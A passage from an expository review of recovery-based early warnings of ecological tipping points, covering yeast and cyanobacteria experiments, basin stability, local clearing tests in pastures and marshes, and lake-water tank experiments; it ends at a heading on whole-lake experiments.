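Slower recovery is a warning that a threshold is approaching. Ghadami, Gourgou and Epureanu (2018), in *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, used the same kind of yeast system to try to forecast where the threshold is. Their method uses the population's growth rate per cell at every density it passes through as it recovers from a large shock, rather than the recovery rate λ near equilibrium.

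If n is the density and μ the driver, the population changes as

dn/dt = n g(n, μ)

where g is the growth rate per cell. In a yeast population with a strong Allee effect, g plotted against density is a hump. It is negative when the population is too sparse or too crowded and positive in between, and it crosses zero at the critical density and again at the stable one. Raising the dilution factor lowers the hump until, at the fold, only its top touches zero. (Ghadami and colleagues call g the recovery rate. It is related to λ, which equals the stable density multiplied by the steepness with which g falls there.)

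The forecast takes five steps:

1. At a given dilution factor, start cultures at various densities below the stable one and measure them every day as they recover.
2. Estimate g at each measured density from the days before and after, as half the difference between the logarithms of those two densities.
3. Fit a quadratic curve to g against density to smooth out the noise, and repeat everything at a second dilution factor.
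4. Pick one density, plot its two values of g against the dilution factor, and extend a straight line until g reaches zero. At that dilution factor, the chosen density should be an equilibrium.
5. Do the same for all the other densities. Together the points trace the stable and unstable equilibria, and the place where they meet is the tipping point.

In the grazing model, the growth rate per unit of vegetation is 1 − X/10 − cX/(X² + 1). At X = 5 this is 0.115 when the grazing pressure c is 2.0, and 0.019 when it is 2.5. A straight line through the two values reaches zero at c = 2.6, where the pasture has an equilibrium of 5.00. Extrapolating λ required squaring it, because the equilibrium moves as c changes and this gives λ a square-root curve. The growth rate needs no squaring because it falls in a straight line when X is fixed.

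The drawback is that the method needs large shocks. The two equilibria of the pasture meet at X = 4.78, and at c = 2.0 it rests at 7.32, so measuring growth at the crucial density means removing 35% of the vegetation. An ordinary recovery test could remove only 5%. Ghadami and colleagues state as a general rule that the forecast can't extend to densities the shocks never reached. They also warn that too large a shock may tip a system that has a second stable state. Larger shocks do stand out better from background noise, and the method loses accuracy when shocks are small and noise is strong.

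The method used recoveries at dilution factors of 1,200 and 1,300 to forecast a collapse at 1,582. In direct observations, the population was stable at 1,400 and went extinct at 1,600, so the forecast fell inside the observed range. To narrow that range, Ghadami and colleagues calibrated a growth model to their measurements and estimated a tipping point of about 1,505.

The forecast is only 5% higher than the model's value. But someone running a population at 1,300 cares about the remaining margin, which is 282 according to the forecast and 205 according to the model. Compared with the model, the forecast overstates the margin by 38%, which could make the population seem safer than it is. The model's figure is also uncertain, because the model doesn't quite match the measured equilibria. Direct observation shows only that the margin is between 100 and 300.

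The method also estimated ecological resilience under harsher conditions than any in which the recoveries took place, which a small recovery test couldn't do. At a dilution factor of 1,400, it predicted a stable density of 57,500 cells per microlitre and a critical density of 24,800, so the population should survive a sudden loss of up to 57%.

A second set of measurements approached the threshold from the other side, at dilution factors of 1,800, 1,700 and 1,600, where every population eventually dies out. Here g is negative at all densities, but its peak gets closer to zero as the dilution factor falls. Cultures therefore took longer to die out at 1,600 than at 1,800, with the slowest decline at around 39,000 cells per microlitre. Extending the lines to zero put the threshold at 1,547, closer to the model's 1,505. Below the threshold, a large enough group of newcomers could establish a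 lasting population. Ghadami and colleagues compare this to a disease outbreak, in which a low level of infection jumps to a high one.

A small shock would probably not have revealed this threshold. Zero density is a stable equilibrium on both sides of it, so λ measured after adding a few cells doesn't fall to zero there. Recovery slows at intermediate densities, which the population reaches only after a large addition of cells.

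### Cultures that adapt

All these forecasts assume that the organisms respond to the driver in the same way throughout. Faassen, Veraart and colleagues (2015), in *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population*, found that cyanobacteria don't always do so. The researchers stressed a population with strong light and later improved the conditions. Its recovery was delayed, as theory predicts for a system with alternative stable states. But the cells adjusted physiologically to high light during the experiment, and the population departed from its predicted path and avoided extinction.

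In the cyanobacteria model, growth is fastest at a light level of 150. If the cells adjust so that this optimum rises to 200, and nothing else changes, the tipping point rises from about 1,047 to about 1,810. A forecast from tests on the original cells would then predict collapse at little more than half the light the adapted culture can withstand. Another recovery test would reveal the change, because at a light level of 1,000 the adapted culture recovers at 0.17 per day, three times the rate of the original cells and about the same as their rate at 600. Repeating the test as conditions change is therefore safer than relying on an old forecast, especially for organisms that can adjust while the tests are being run.

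Faassen and colleagues also warn that slow dynamics can hide which state a population is really in. The simple fold equation, dx/dt = μ − x², can be used to estimate for how long. Just beyond the fold, where μ is slightly negative, the system has no equilibrium nearby but takes about π/√|μ| to drift away, roughly six times the return time at the same distance on the safe side. During that time, a doomed population can look stable. Removing some of the cells would reveal its true state, because the population wouldn't make up the loss.

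### Many copies of one species

Replication made these experiments far more precise than most field studies can be. In five days, 46 yeast cultures provide 184 pairs of successive daily densities from which to estimate autocorrelation. A single culture would need half a year of constant conditions to provide as many. At about ten doublings a day, it would also go through some 1,800 generations, giving the yeast plenty of time to evolve. *Early warning signals* (2013), a review of when such signals can be expected, counts the yeast and cyanobacteria experiments among the best demonstrations that living populations have folds and that warning signals can precede them, but adds that there must be enough samples, replicates and controls.

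Replicates also make large shocks practical. Ghadami and colleagues could start new cultures at any density they wanted to study, and it didn't matter if some died.

Each culture was a single, well-mixed population without neighbours, and the experimenters varied one driver at a time. With only one species, there is little doubt about what to disturb and what to measure. *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse* (2013) studies a harder case, with two strains of yeast. One makes invertase, the enzyme that breaks down sucrose, and the other lacks the gene for it and lives on the sugar that the first releases. The test worked in single-species cultures, but slowing may not show up clearly when strains depend on each other like this.

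The researchers picked yeast and cyanobacteria because yeast cells share sugar and cyanobacteria shade one another, which ought to produce a fold. *Early warning signals* notes that most experimental evaluations have concentrated on this favourable case. These experiments are good evidence that recovery slows in front of a fold, but they don't show how likely a particular fish stock is to have one. *Phase transition behaviour in yeast and bacterial populations under stress* cites other studies in which populations declined without any sign of critical slowing down.

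## What recovery from a small shock cannot reveal

Every recovery test relies on the assumption that the recovery rate λ and ecological resilience fall together, so that slower recovery means the largest shock the system can survive is smaller. This is guaranteed near a fold, because the two quantities are proportional there, but not farther away, where a warning would be most useful.

Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, give a model of the Amazon rainforest in which the assumption fails completely. Trees draw water from the soil and release it into the air, which adds to the rain, so a dry region can support forest only if enough forest is already there. If C is the share of land under forest,

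dC/dt = r(1 − C)C − xC above a critical cover, and −xC below it

where r is the growth rate and x the death rate. The forest settles at C = 1 − x/r and recovers at a rate λ = r − x. With r = 1 and x = 0.2, it covers 80% of the land and λ is 0.8. A drier climate raises the critical cover and changes nothing else. If the critical cover rises from 20% to 70%, the loss that the forest can survive shrinks from 60% of the land to 10%, and λ is still 0.8.

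This model escapes the proof that recovery slows at a threshold because its growth rate jumps at the critical cover, and the proof covers only continuous equations. But smooth systems can behave almost as badly. Menck and colleagues mention a damped driven pendulum. If a constant force P twists the pendulum to one side and friction has strength α, its angle x obeys

x″ = P − sin x − αx′

The pendulum has a fold at P = 1, beyond which it has no resting position. Below the fold, a small push makes it swing, and the swings shrink at a rate λ = α/2. With α = 0.1, λ stays at 0.05 until P reaches 0.999997. But the angle between the resting position and the point of no return shrinks from 180° at P = 0 to 52° at P = 0.9. The frequency of the swings also falls by about a third over the same range, so an experimenter could still detect the change by timing the swings as well as measuring their decay.

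### Different drivers, different paths

Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015), in *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, tested the assumption in the sugar-sharing yeast that had earlier shown slowing before a fold. In one group of cultures they raised the dilution factor by 10% a day, starting from 500, and in another they cut the sucrose by 20% a day. Both groups collapsed within about three weeks. Fluctuations grew beforehand in both, but less clearly in the group with falling sucrose.

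A dilution factor and a sugar concentration have no common unit, so the researchers couldn't directly compare how close the two groups were to their tipping points. They used basin size as the common scale. In cultures held at fixed conditions, they measured the stable and critical densities and calculated λ from how each day's density depended on the previous day's.

They then plotted λ, which they call stability, against the distance to the basin edge, which they call resilience. A safe population is at the top right, and a fold is at the bottom left, where both quantities are zero. Each driver moves the population along a different path between the two. As dilution increased, λ dropped early, while the basin was still wide. As sucrose decreased, λ stayed high for longer, so the same shrinkage of the basin produced a weaker warning. The path for salt, a third driver, lay between these two.

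Their growth model helps to explain the difference. It represents scarcer food by a lower carrying capacity, the density at which growth stops. Solving it with the published settings gives these values, with densities in cells per microlitre:

| Dilution factor | Carrying capacity | Stable density | Distance to basin edge | Largest survivable loss | λ per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 176,000 | 138,900 | 137,600 | 99% | 1.27 |
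| 600 | 95,300 | 70,100 | 68,800 | 98% | 1.04 |
| 600 | 52,800 | 35,300 | 33,900 | 96% | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 176,000 | 92,000 | 79,500 | 86% | 0.45 |
| 1,044 | 176,000 | 84,500 | 68,700 | 81% | 0.37 |

Halving the basin by cutting food lowers λ by 18%, from 1.27 to 1.04, while halving it by diluting more lowers λ by 71%, to 0.37. Cutting food mostly makes the population smaller and leaves each day's regrowth much as before. With more dilution, every surviving cell has to divide more often to make up the loss, which weakens the regrowth.

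When both drivers change at once, recovery can speed up even as the basin edge gets closer. Dai and colleagues simulated a population whose food became scarcer while its dilution eased, a change from the fourth row of the table to the third. The distance to the basin edge shrinks by 57%, but the recovery rate λ rises by 81%. They compare this to a wildlife population that keeps losing habitat while people hunt it less. A manager who relied on recovery tests would conclude that the population was getting safer.

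Whether that conclusion is wrong depends on whether the shock removes a fixed number of individuals, as a fishing fleet with a fixed quota does, or a share of them, as a poison or a hard frost does. After the change, the population can survive losing fewer cells than before, but those cells make up 96% of the total instead of 86%. If resilience means the largest survivable share, all five rows rank in the same order by λ and by resilience, because in this model both depend on almost the same combination of the two drivers. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a ratio of densities may be the better measure when shocks are proportional to the population. By that measure, the test does not fail in their example.

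The break was also only simulated. In the real cultures, λ and basin size fell together over a wide range of conditions under each of the three drivers. They also fall together in the grazing model. So the link usually holds within one system under one driver, although the rainforest model shows that it doesn't always. An experimenter who keeps other conditions constant can reasonably read a fall in λ as a sign that the basin is shrinking. Working out how much it has shrunk requires knowing the path that λ and basin size follow together under that driver.

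### Where a shock lands and which way it pushes

One population can be closer to its tipping point than another and still survive larger shocks. Limdi, Pérez-Escudero and colleagues (2018), in *Asymmetric migration decreases stability but increases resilience in a heterogeneous metapopulation*, connected ten yeast cultures in a star, with one in the centre and nine around it. After each daily dilution, 60% of the cells in each outer culture moved to the centre, and 60% of the central cells spread evenly over the outer nine. This made the centre crowded and the outer cultures sparse.

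At a dilution factor of 1,300, all three stars died out, while all four sets of unconnected cultures survived. The outer cultures couldn't withstand both dilution and emigration, and once they had gone, the centre kept losing migrants without receiving any. But at a dilution factor of 750, all three stars recovered after 32 grams of salt per litre were added to the medium for one day, whereas four of the five unconnected sets died out. The dense central culture survived the salt and then repopulated the others.

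The numbers are small, though the pattern was the same whether the cultures contained one strain or two. Limdi and colleagues didn't time recovery from small shocks (by "stability" they mean tolerance of lasting harsh conditions), so the experiment doesn't compare λ with basin size. It does show that the margin in the driver and the largest survivable pulse can rank two populations in opposite orders, so someone who used the exact tipping points to predict which population would survive the salt would have picked the wrong one.

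Recovery from a small pulse also cannot show which direction of disturbance is dangerous. A small enough pulse gives the same λ in either direction, even if the basin has an edge on only one side. In the grazing model, removing too much vegetation makes the pasture collapse, but any amount of extra vegetation dies back.

Axelrod, Sanchez and Gore (2015), in *Phenotypic states become increasingly sensitive to perturbations near a bifurcation*, tested how shocks affect an artificial genetic switch in yeast. The switch consists of two genes whose proteins block each other, so a cell glows either green or red, and its descendants can keep that colour for more than 80 divisions. The researchers varied the dose of a chemical that favours red, exposed green cells to heat, salt, ethanol or glucose for a day, and then let them recover. Few or none switched to red at a low dose, but nearly all did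 at a dose close to the threshold, compared with about 0.5% of unshocked cells.

Red cells also have a threshold, at low doses. None of the four shocks made them more likely to switch as they approached it, and heat, salt and ethanol made them redder. A different chemical, which pushed them towards green, switched more of them near the threshold. Their basin had shrunk too, but the four general shocks pushed them away from its edge. So even a test with a large shock can miss an approaching threshold if the experimenter picks the shock for convenience.

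Passive monitoring would have given no warning here, because the variation in brightness among cells that hadn't switched stayed flat even very close to the threshold.

### Slowing without a collapse

Recovery can also slow when no collapse is coming. In *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013) reduced the amount of vegetation that the land can carry in the grazing model from 10 units to 2. The fold disappears, and the vegetation declines smoothly as grazing increases. Recovery still slows during this decline, and variance and autocorrelation still rise.

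In that version of the model, recovery tests can produce a convincing false alarm. The recovery rate λ is 1 without grazing, falls to 0.50 at a grazing pressure of 1.0, and then rises again. A farmer who ran tests at pressures of 0.5 and 0.8 would measure rates of 0.68 and 0.53. Extending a straight line through λ² would predict a collapse at 1.28, but there is no collapse there, and λ is 0.54. A third test at 1.0 would reveal the error, because the line predicts a rate of 0.41 there and the farmer would measure 0.50.

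Kéfi and colleagues found the same slowing before the onset of cycles. In their model of a consumer and its food supply, λ drops from 0.047 to 0.013 as the amount of food the environment can carry rises from 2.0 to 2.4. At 2.6, λ reaches zero and the populations start to rise and fall in a regular cycle, which is small at first. Slowing therefore shows that a system is becoming more sensitive to disturbance, but not what will happen next. The behaviour of the state variable can help to distinguish the cases. Before cycles begin, the system overshoots and swings after each pulse, while before a transcritical bifurcation the population dwindles towards zero.

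Some false alarms occur without any change in λ. *Illusions of Criticality* (Troude, Lera and colleagues, 2024) shows that one-sided interactions between variables can temporarily produce all the usual passive signals in a system that remains stable. Suppose x decays at a rate of 1 and y at a rate of 2, and y pushes x upwards with a strength of 10. A pulse of size 1 in y then drives x up to 2.5 before both die away. Doubling the strength to 20 raises the peak to 5 without changing the decay rates. Random shocks to y would also make x fluctuate more, as they would near a tipping point. A recovery test gives the right λ as long as the experimenter waits for the peak to pass. But if the edge of the basin is at x = 4, the same pulse is harmless at a strength of 10 and could push the system out of the basin at 20, even though λ is the same.

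### Collapse without slowing

Warnings based on slowing assume that the present state ends through a loss of stability, as *Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) points out. Random fluctuations can also end it, as they did in Wagener's simulation. According to Dai and colleagues, when the fluctuations are weak, the risk depends on λd², where λ is the recovery rate and d is the distance to the basin edge. For the simple fold equation, the average escape time grows roughly as e^(λd²/(3σ²)), where σ is the strength of the random shocks. With λ and d both at 2, raising σ from 0.4 to 0.6 shortens this time about 10,000-fold but doesn't change the recovery rate, so an experimenter has to measure the background noise as well.

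Looking back at past collapses doesn't solve this problem. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) explains that a chance run of shocks large enough to tip a system shows unusually high variance and autocorrelation. Researchers who study only records that ended in collapse can therefore mistake this chance pattern for a sign of slowing recovery.

A sudden jump in the driver can tip a system that would survive a gradual rise to the same level. Sreelatha, Radhakrishnan and Sujith (2026), in *Shock-induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system*, showed this with an electrically heated grid in an air duct, where heat and sound can reinforce each other until the duct roars. When they raised the voltage very slowly, the roar began at about 2.26 volts, and when they lowered it, the roar stopped at about 2.08. Raising the voltage gradually to 2.16 left the duct quiet in all ten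 trials, but jumping from 0.50 to 2.16 volts in 0.3 milliseconds set off the roar in all ten. Their model suggests that the jump sharply raised the grid's temperature and pushed the system out of the quiet state's basin of attraction. They didn't time recovery, but a small-shock test in the quiet duct at 2.16 volts would have shown a stable state.

A driver that changes steadily can also tip a system without crossing any threshold, as the cyanobacteria model did when the light rose too fast. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) pictures the whole landscape of valleys sliding sideways while the ball stays roughly where it was. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, worked out the critical speed for the fold. With the signs arranged as in the earlier fold equation, their example is

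dx/dt = μ − (x − p)²

where the driver p moves the equilibrium without changing the shape of its basin. At any fixed p, λ is 2√μ. If p rises at a speed r, the distance y = x − p obeys dy/dt = μ − r − y², which has no equilibrium once r exceeds μ. With μ = 1, every recovery test at a fixed p gives a healthy λ of 2, yet the system tips if p rises faster than 1.

The recovery rate helps determine the safe speed, because a system that recovers quickly stays closer to its moving equilibrium. In the linear approximation, the lag is r/λ, and the system tips when the lag exceeds the distance to the basin edge. But this approximation gives a critical speed of 4 here, four times too high, because the pull toward equilibrium actually weakens as the system falls behind.

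A recovery test would work better if it were done while the driver is moving. At r = 0.9, a small deviation decays at 2√0.1, or 0.63, instead of 2. The experimenter would need to compare the disturbed system with an undisturbed copy under the same moving driver. The test works only if the driver's change stays steady enough throughout. *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping* (Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin, 2026) finds that methods based on slowing recovery are uninformative when rapid changes make a system sensitive only for a limited time. The paper instead estimates the distance to the threshold between two eventual outcomes. In its example, this requires a model of Atlantic currents and a specified course for the driver.

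### Testing with large shocks

The direct alternative is to apply large shocks and count how often the system returns. Menck and colleagues call the resulting share *basin stability*. They choose a range of possible states, start the system from T states picked at random within it, and count the number M that lead back to the desired equilibrium. The estimate is M/T. If the true share is S, the standard error is

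√(S(1 − S)/T)

which is below 0.023 for 500 trials. This error doesn't depend on the number of variables, so the method works for large networks whose basins nobody could map.

As Menck and colleagues made the connections in networks of 100 oscillators more random, the standard measure of stability, which is based on small deviations, improved. But basin stability fell sharply, meaning that the synchronised state survived fewer large shocks. They suggest that this conflict explains why real power grids and nerve networks are more regular than would be best for recovering from small shocks.

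The method needs many trials, many of which end in collapse, so it suits computer models and yeast better than lakes. Even where copies are easy to make, rare failures take many trials to find. If one shock in 500 is fatal, a run of 500 trials has a 37% chance of producing no fatal shocks. Halving the standard error takes four times as many trials.

The result also depends on the range of shocks the experimenter chooses. Basin stability is an average over that range, so it can be high even when a small shock in one direction prevents recovery. It also does not measure how long recovery takes. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (2016) offers a version that counts only returns within an acceptable time, which combines the two meanings of resilience in one number.

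Complicated basins are a further difficulty. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) finds that basin stability estimates remain meaningful when the edge of the basin is infinitely jagged, but reach their limits when the basin is full of holes. Two almost identical shocks can then have different outcomes anywhere in the basin, so surviving one shock is little evidence that the system will survive the next.

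## Disturbing small areas and outdoor tanks

Recovery tests are harder to run outdoors than in a yeast culture. Nobody can remove 10% of the coral from an entire reef, and natural fluctuations might hide such a small loss. Ecologists therefore often disturb a small area strongly instead of the whole system weakly. They clear a patch completely, leave its surroundings alone and time the regrowth. They can also move part of the ecosystem into tanks, where they can disturb as much of it as they like.

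### Clearing a patch instead of thinning everything

In *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances as an Indicator*, van de Leemput, Dakos and colleagues (2017) ran the grazed pasture model on a square of land 100 metres wide to find out whether a local test can replace a system-wide one. Plants spread to neighbouring ground by diffusion, at a rate D of 2.5 square metres per day. In the weak, system-wide test, the researchers removed 10% of the vegetation everywhere. In the local test, they removed all of it from a 10-metre square in the middle, which is 1% of the landscape. They ran both tests at a harvest rate (the grazing pressure c) of 2, far from the fold at 2.604, and again at 2.55, close to it.

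Recovery took longer at 2.55 in both tests. In the weak test this is ordinary critical slowing down, and the return time calculated from the model's equation rises from 2.1 to 7.3 days. After the local clearing, regrowth didn't always follow an exponential curve, so the researchers measured how long the centre of the patch took to return to within 0.1 grams per square metre of its earlier level.

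Recovery in the local test slows for a different reason. Clearing a patch disturbs it enough to put it in the basin of attraction of the overgrazed state, where it would stay if it were isolated from its surroundings. It recovers only because plants spread in from the edges. Heavier grazing leaves less vegetation around the patch and removes more of the plants that arrive, so the patch takes longer to fill.

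Refilling has its own threshold. Along a straight boundary between green and overgrazed pasture, the green side advances when grazing is light and the overgrazed side advances when it is heavy. The *Maxwell point* is the grazing pressure at which the boundary stands still. It is the value of c at which the integral of the growth curve between the two stable equilibria is zero. For this pasture it is about 2.35, well below the fold. Above it, a small clearing can still close because plants spread in from all sides, as the 1% clearing did at 2.55, but a large enough clearing expands until the whole pasture collapses. A 5% clearing triggers a collapse at a lower grazing pressure than a 1% clearing does.

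Slow local recovery is therefore a sign that the pasture is losing its ability to regrow over a clearing of that size. It doesn't directly measure the distance to the fold, and experimenters who clear patches of different sizes can't compare their results without correcting for size.

Whether a clearing counts as large depends on how fast the plants spread. If the cleared area and the dispersal rate D both increase fivefold, the equation gives the same recovery time, as long as the patch is far from the edge of the landscape. Clearing 5% of a pasture is then the same test as clearing 1% of one whose plants spread a fifth as fast. If dispersal is fast enough to mix the whole system, a local loss soon spreads thinly across it, and it makes more sense to monitor the total.

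In a landscape of separate patches, such as ponds, a cleared patch can also fail to recover. Suppose it has four neighbours, each with the normal biomass of 5.55 at a harvest rate of 2.55. When the patch has regrown to 1.6, it loses 0.49 units per day more to harvesting than it gains from growth. If each link carries 2% of the difference in biomass per day, the neighbours supply 4 × 0.02 × (5.55 − 1.6), or 0.32 units, too little to offset the loss. At 10%, they supply 1.58 units and the patch recovers. Van de Leemput and colleagues used these two dispersal rates and found that patches failed to recover over a wider range of harvest rates at the lower one.

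Real landscapes are also uneven. When the researchers varied the plants' growth rate by up to 20% from place to place and cleared random areas, the average recovery rate still fell as harvesting increased. Individual results scattered widely, though, so one clearing on its own is weak evidence about the landscape. Correcting for the size of each clearing, or for the number of neighbours each patch had, reduced the scatter.

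Experiments confirm that neighbouring patches affect recovery. In small laboratory communities of protozoa and rotifers, *Effects of Connectivity and Recurrent Local Disturbances on Community Structure* reports that disturbed patches recovered faster when they were connected to undisturbed ones, though only five of the eight species showed the effect. Recovery time also depends on chance. In a seagrass model in *Speeding up the recovery of coastal habitats through management interventions*, a disturbed patch of *Zostera* with one connected meadow took a median of 4.8 years to recover, but 95% of outcomes fell between 0.4 and 20.4 years. If a current that carries seeds changes course, recovery can slow even though the meadow is no closer to collapse.

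### Measuring distance instead of time

Recovery can also be measured over distance. A population is sparser than normal next to a permanently bad patch and gets denser farther away. The *recovery length* is the distance over which it returns to its normal density. An observer can measure this in a single survey, without waiting for regrowth.

For a mild disturbance, the recovery length follows from the recovery rate. Let u be the shortfall in density at a distance x from the bad patch. The shortfall spreads outwards by diffusion while local growth repairs it, and the two processes balance when

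D u″ = λu

The solution shrinks with distance as e^(−x/L), where

L = √(D/λ)

L, the spatial counterpart of the return time, is the distance over which the shortfall drops to 37% of its size at the edge. In the pasture with D = 2.5, L is 2.3 metres at a grazing pressure of 2.0, 3.6 metres at 2.5 and 8.1 metres at 2.6. The return time grows twelvefold over this range, but L grows only 3.5-fold because it is proportional to the square root of the return time.

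A severe bad patch would give an earlier warning. If a farmer kept a wide strip along one side of the pasture completely bare, the damage would spread across the whole pasture once grazing pressure passed the Maxwell point at 2.35. The formula still gives a length of about 3 metres at that point, so the measured length would grow much faster than the formula predicts.

Dai, Korolev and Gore (2013), in *Slower Recovery in Space before Collapse of Connected Populations*, proposed recovery length as a measure and tested it on yeast cultures that exchanged cells. They placed the cultures next to a bad habitat where, according to MIT News, only one yeast cell in 2,500 survived each day. That is harsher than the dilution of about 1 in 1,600 that wiped out every culture in earlier experiments on isolated yeast. The cultures nearest the bad habitat struggled most to maintain their density, and the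 recovery length increased substantially before the connected populations collapsed. The usual passive indicators also rose, but less than in isolated cultures, possibly because migration evens out local fluctuations. Dai and colleagues concluded that recovery length can give a better warning in populations that are spread out in space.

Ecologists later tested the idea on a rocky shore, in an experiment published in 2017. A canopy of the brown seaweed *Cystoseira* shelters many smaller species there, but low mats of turf algae can replace it. The researchers thinned the canopy to different degrees and measured how far turf spread into the thinned areas from patches where it already dominated. Turf spread farther where they had removed more canopy, as the theory predicts for a system approaching a tipping point. This is evidence that the measurement works outside the laboratory, despite waves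 and weather. It is weaker evidence that farther spread signals a threshold, because a thinner canopy also gives turf more room and light, which could make it spread farther even if the change from canopy to turf were gradual.

### Clearing experiments on the coast

Tidal marshes suit local tests because the driver, time under water, varies over a short distance. Plants near the sea are submerged for more of the day than plants farther inland. Marsh plants also trap silt, which raises the ground and reduces flooding, so a marsh that loses its plants may become a mudflat and stay bare.

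van Belzen, van de Koppel and colleagues (2017), in *Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation*, worked at two marshes in the Netherlands, Hellegat and Paulina, and at one on the Blackwater River in Maryland. Instead of clearing plants where they grew, the researchers dug up tussocks and replanted them at different heights. This let them test heights below the present edge of the marsh, and it avoided comparing plants with different histories. At each of six heights at the Dutch sites, they clipped five tussocks to the ground and left five intact. In Maryland they grew bulrushes in two stands of 54 pipes, each with nine rows at different heights, and clipped all the plants in one stand.

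They harvested everything at the end of the season and calculated the recovery rate from this one measurement:

λ = −ln(1 − f)/Δt

where f is the biomass of the clipped tussocks as a share of the biomass of the intact ones, and Δt is the time since clipping. At Hellegat, where Δt was 104 days, a tussock that had regrown 60% of the biomass would have a recovery rate of 0.0088 per day. The formula assumes an exponential return, which a single measurement can't check.

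Recovery slowed with more flooding at all three sites, but flooding explained only 18% of the variation between tussocks at Hellegat and 28% at Paulina. The researchers also used more than 25 years of aerial photographs of the Dutch marshes to time how long vegetation took to return where it had disappeared, and calculated two passive indicators from the differences between neighbouring areas in a single year's image. The table gives the percentage of the variation in each measure that flooding time explained:

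| Measure | Hellegat | Paulina | Blackwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrowth after clipping | 18% | 28% | 66% |
| Recovery in aerial photographs | 83% | 59% | – |
| Spatial variance | 51% | 0% | – |
| Correlation between neighbours | 59% | 20% | – |

The passive indicators showed a significant trend only at Hellegat, and they barely changed until the plants were under water about 32% of the time. Recovery measured from the photographs slowed steadily along the whole gradient. Each data point from the photographs combines many small squares of marsh with the same flooding time, which hides much of the scatter, so the high percentages for the photographs don't mean they are more accurate than clipping.

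Other experiments on rocky shores found a similar contrast in the films of microscopic algae on the rock. Recovery from small disturbances took longer as the temperature rose, but the passive indicators did not show the change.

Regrowth may be slower at the seaward edge simply because flooding slows plant growth directly. Recovery would then slow down whether or not a threshold was near, as it would in a cold spell. Dividing by the biomass of intact tussocks at the same height only partly corrects for this, because the intact tussocks started with a full set of shoots. Van Belzen and colleagues have separate evidence for a threshold. Photographs of the Dutch marshes show mostly dense vegetation or bare mud at intermediate heights, with little in between, and earlier experiments there found that plants establish themselves only above a certain density. Even so, comparing places at different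 heights may not show how one place would change as the sea rises.

In seagrass, stress increases in the opposite direction, because plants higher up the shore dry out at low tide. *Evidence for ‘critical slowing down’ in seagrass* (2018) describes an experiment at the Banc d'Arguin in Mauritania, at the southern limit of the species' range. The researchers removed the seagrass and the animals in the sediment from patches of 1 and 9 square metres. Recovery was six times slower in the high zone than in the low zone. Large patches in the low zone recovered faster than small ones in the high zone, so patch size can't account for the difference. But the variables that best explained the recovery rate were sediment accumulation and the density of the microbial film on the sediment. The slowing may therefore reflect local conditions for regrowth as much as the distance to a tipping point.

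A clearing experiment can also show no sign of fragility until the whole canopy is gone. In Tamburello (2019), researchers removed different amounts of canopy from forests of another *Cystoseira* species in nutrient-poor water. They added nutrients to some plots and worked both inside the forest and beside areas that sea urchins had grazed bare. The forests recovered from any partial damage. Algal mats or urchin barrens expanded only when removal of the whole canopy was combined with either scarce nutrients or heavy grazing. Removing only half the canopy would have made the forest look healthy without revealing the conditions under which it could be lost.

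### Repeated shocks in tanks of lake water

Tanks let experimenters control the driver and disturb a community of many species, rather than a single-species culture. In *Phytoplankton responses to repeated pulse perturbations*, Stelzer, Mesman and colleagues (2022) combined a press with a series of pulses. They filled eighteen 10-litre containers with water from a Dutch lake and kept them indoors at 20°C for 105 days. Six containers served as controls. The other twelve received phosphate in three steps, meant to raise total phosphorus to about 35 times its starting level in six of them and 70 times in the other six.

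The pulses came on days 4, 40 and 68. Each time, the researchers removed part of the water from every container (50%, then 15%, then 30%), killed most of the organisms in it overnight with hydrogen peroxide, and poured it back. The dead cells released nutrients that fed the surviving algae, so chlorophyll rose sharply after each pulse and later fell. The researchers were therefore tracking the end of an algal bloom rather than regrowth after a loss.

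They measured how completely the chlorophyll returned, not how fast. If D₀ is the height of the peak above the earlier level and Dₓ is the difference that remains at the end of the cycle, their recovery index is

2D₀/(D₀ + Dₓ) − 1

before they rescaled it. A full return gives 1 and no return gives 0. If chlorophyll rises from 10 to 50 and falls back to 20, the index is 0.6.

Phosphate had no significant effect on this index. It roughly doubled the absolute height of the chlorophyll peaks, but the peaks were no higher relative to the level before each one. Recovery became less complete with each pulse, and after the third, some containers did not recover at all, with or without added phosphate.

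The lack of a phosphate effect shows that a large, harmful change in a driver can leave recovery looking the same. It doesn't refute the theory of critical slowing down, because nobody had shown that these containers had a tipping point or that phosphate was moving them towards one. The researchers also added the phosphate just after each pulse, so the driver changed at the start of the recovery they were measuring.

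If each test on a system makes the next recovery worse, the results of a series of tests will look like the approach of a tipping point even when the driver hasn't changed. Stelzer and colleagues attribute the decline to the pulses, but every container received all three, so 105 days in a small container could have contributed. An experimenter could separate the effects of testing and time by leaving some tanks undisturbed until the last pulse and comparing their recovery with that of tanks that received every pulse. The choice of state variable could also have hidden lasting damage. Chlorophyll recovered after the first pulse, but the total volume of microbes never returned to its earlier level, which suggests that the mix of species had changed.

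## Whole-lake experiments

Some ecologists experiment on entire lakes because a 10-litre container of lake water leaves out the fish, the deep water and the mud. In the best-known of these experiments, they changed a driver, such as the number of predatory fish or the supply of nutrients, and watched the lake's ordinary fluctuations for signs of slowing. They applied a press but no pulse, so they could not time the recovery from a known shock. These experiments test passive indicators in a real ecosystem and aren't recovery tests in the strict sense, although a few studies of lakes and ponds have timed the return from a pulse of nutrients.

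Most of the work took place in Peter Lake and Paul Lake, at a University of Notre Dame research station in northern Michigan. According to *Time scale of resilience loss* (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019), they were once the two basins of a single hourglass-shaped lake. An earthen dike now separates them. Peter covers 2.7 hectares and Paul 1.7. Because the lakes share the same weather, researchers can manipulate Peter and use Paul as a reference to see what would probably have happened without the manipulation.

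### Adding bass to Peter Lake

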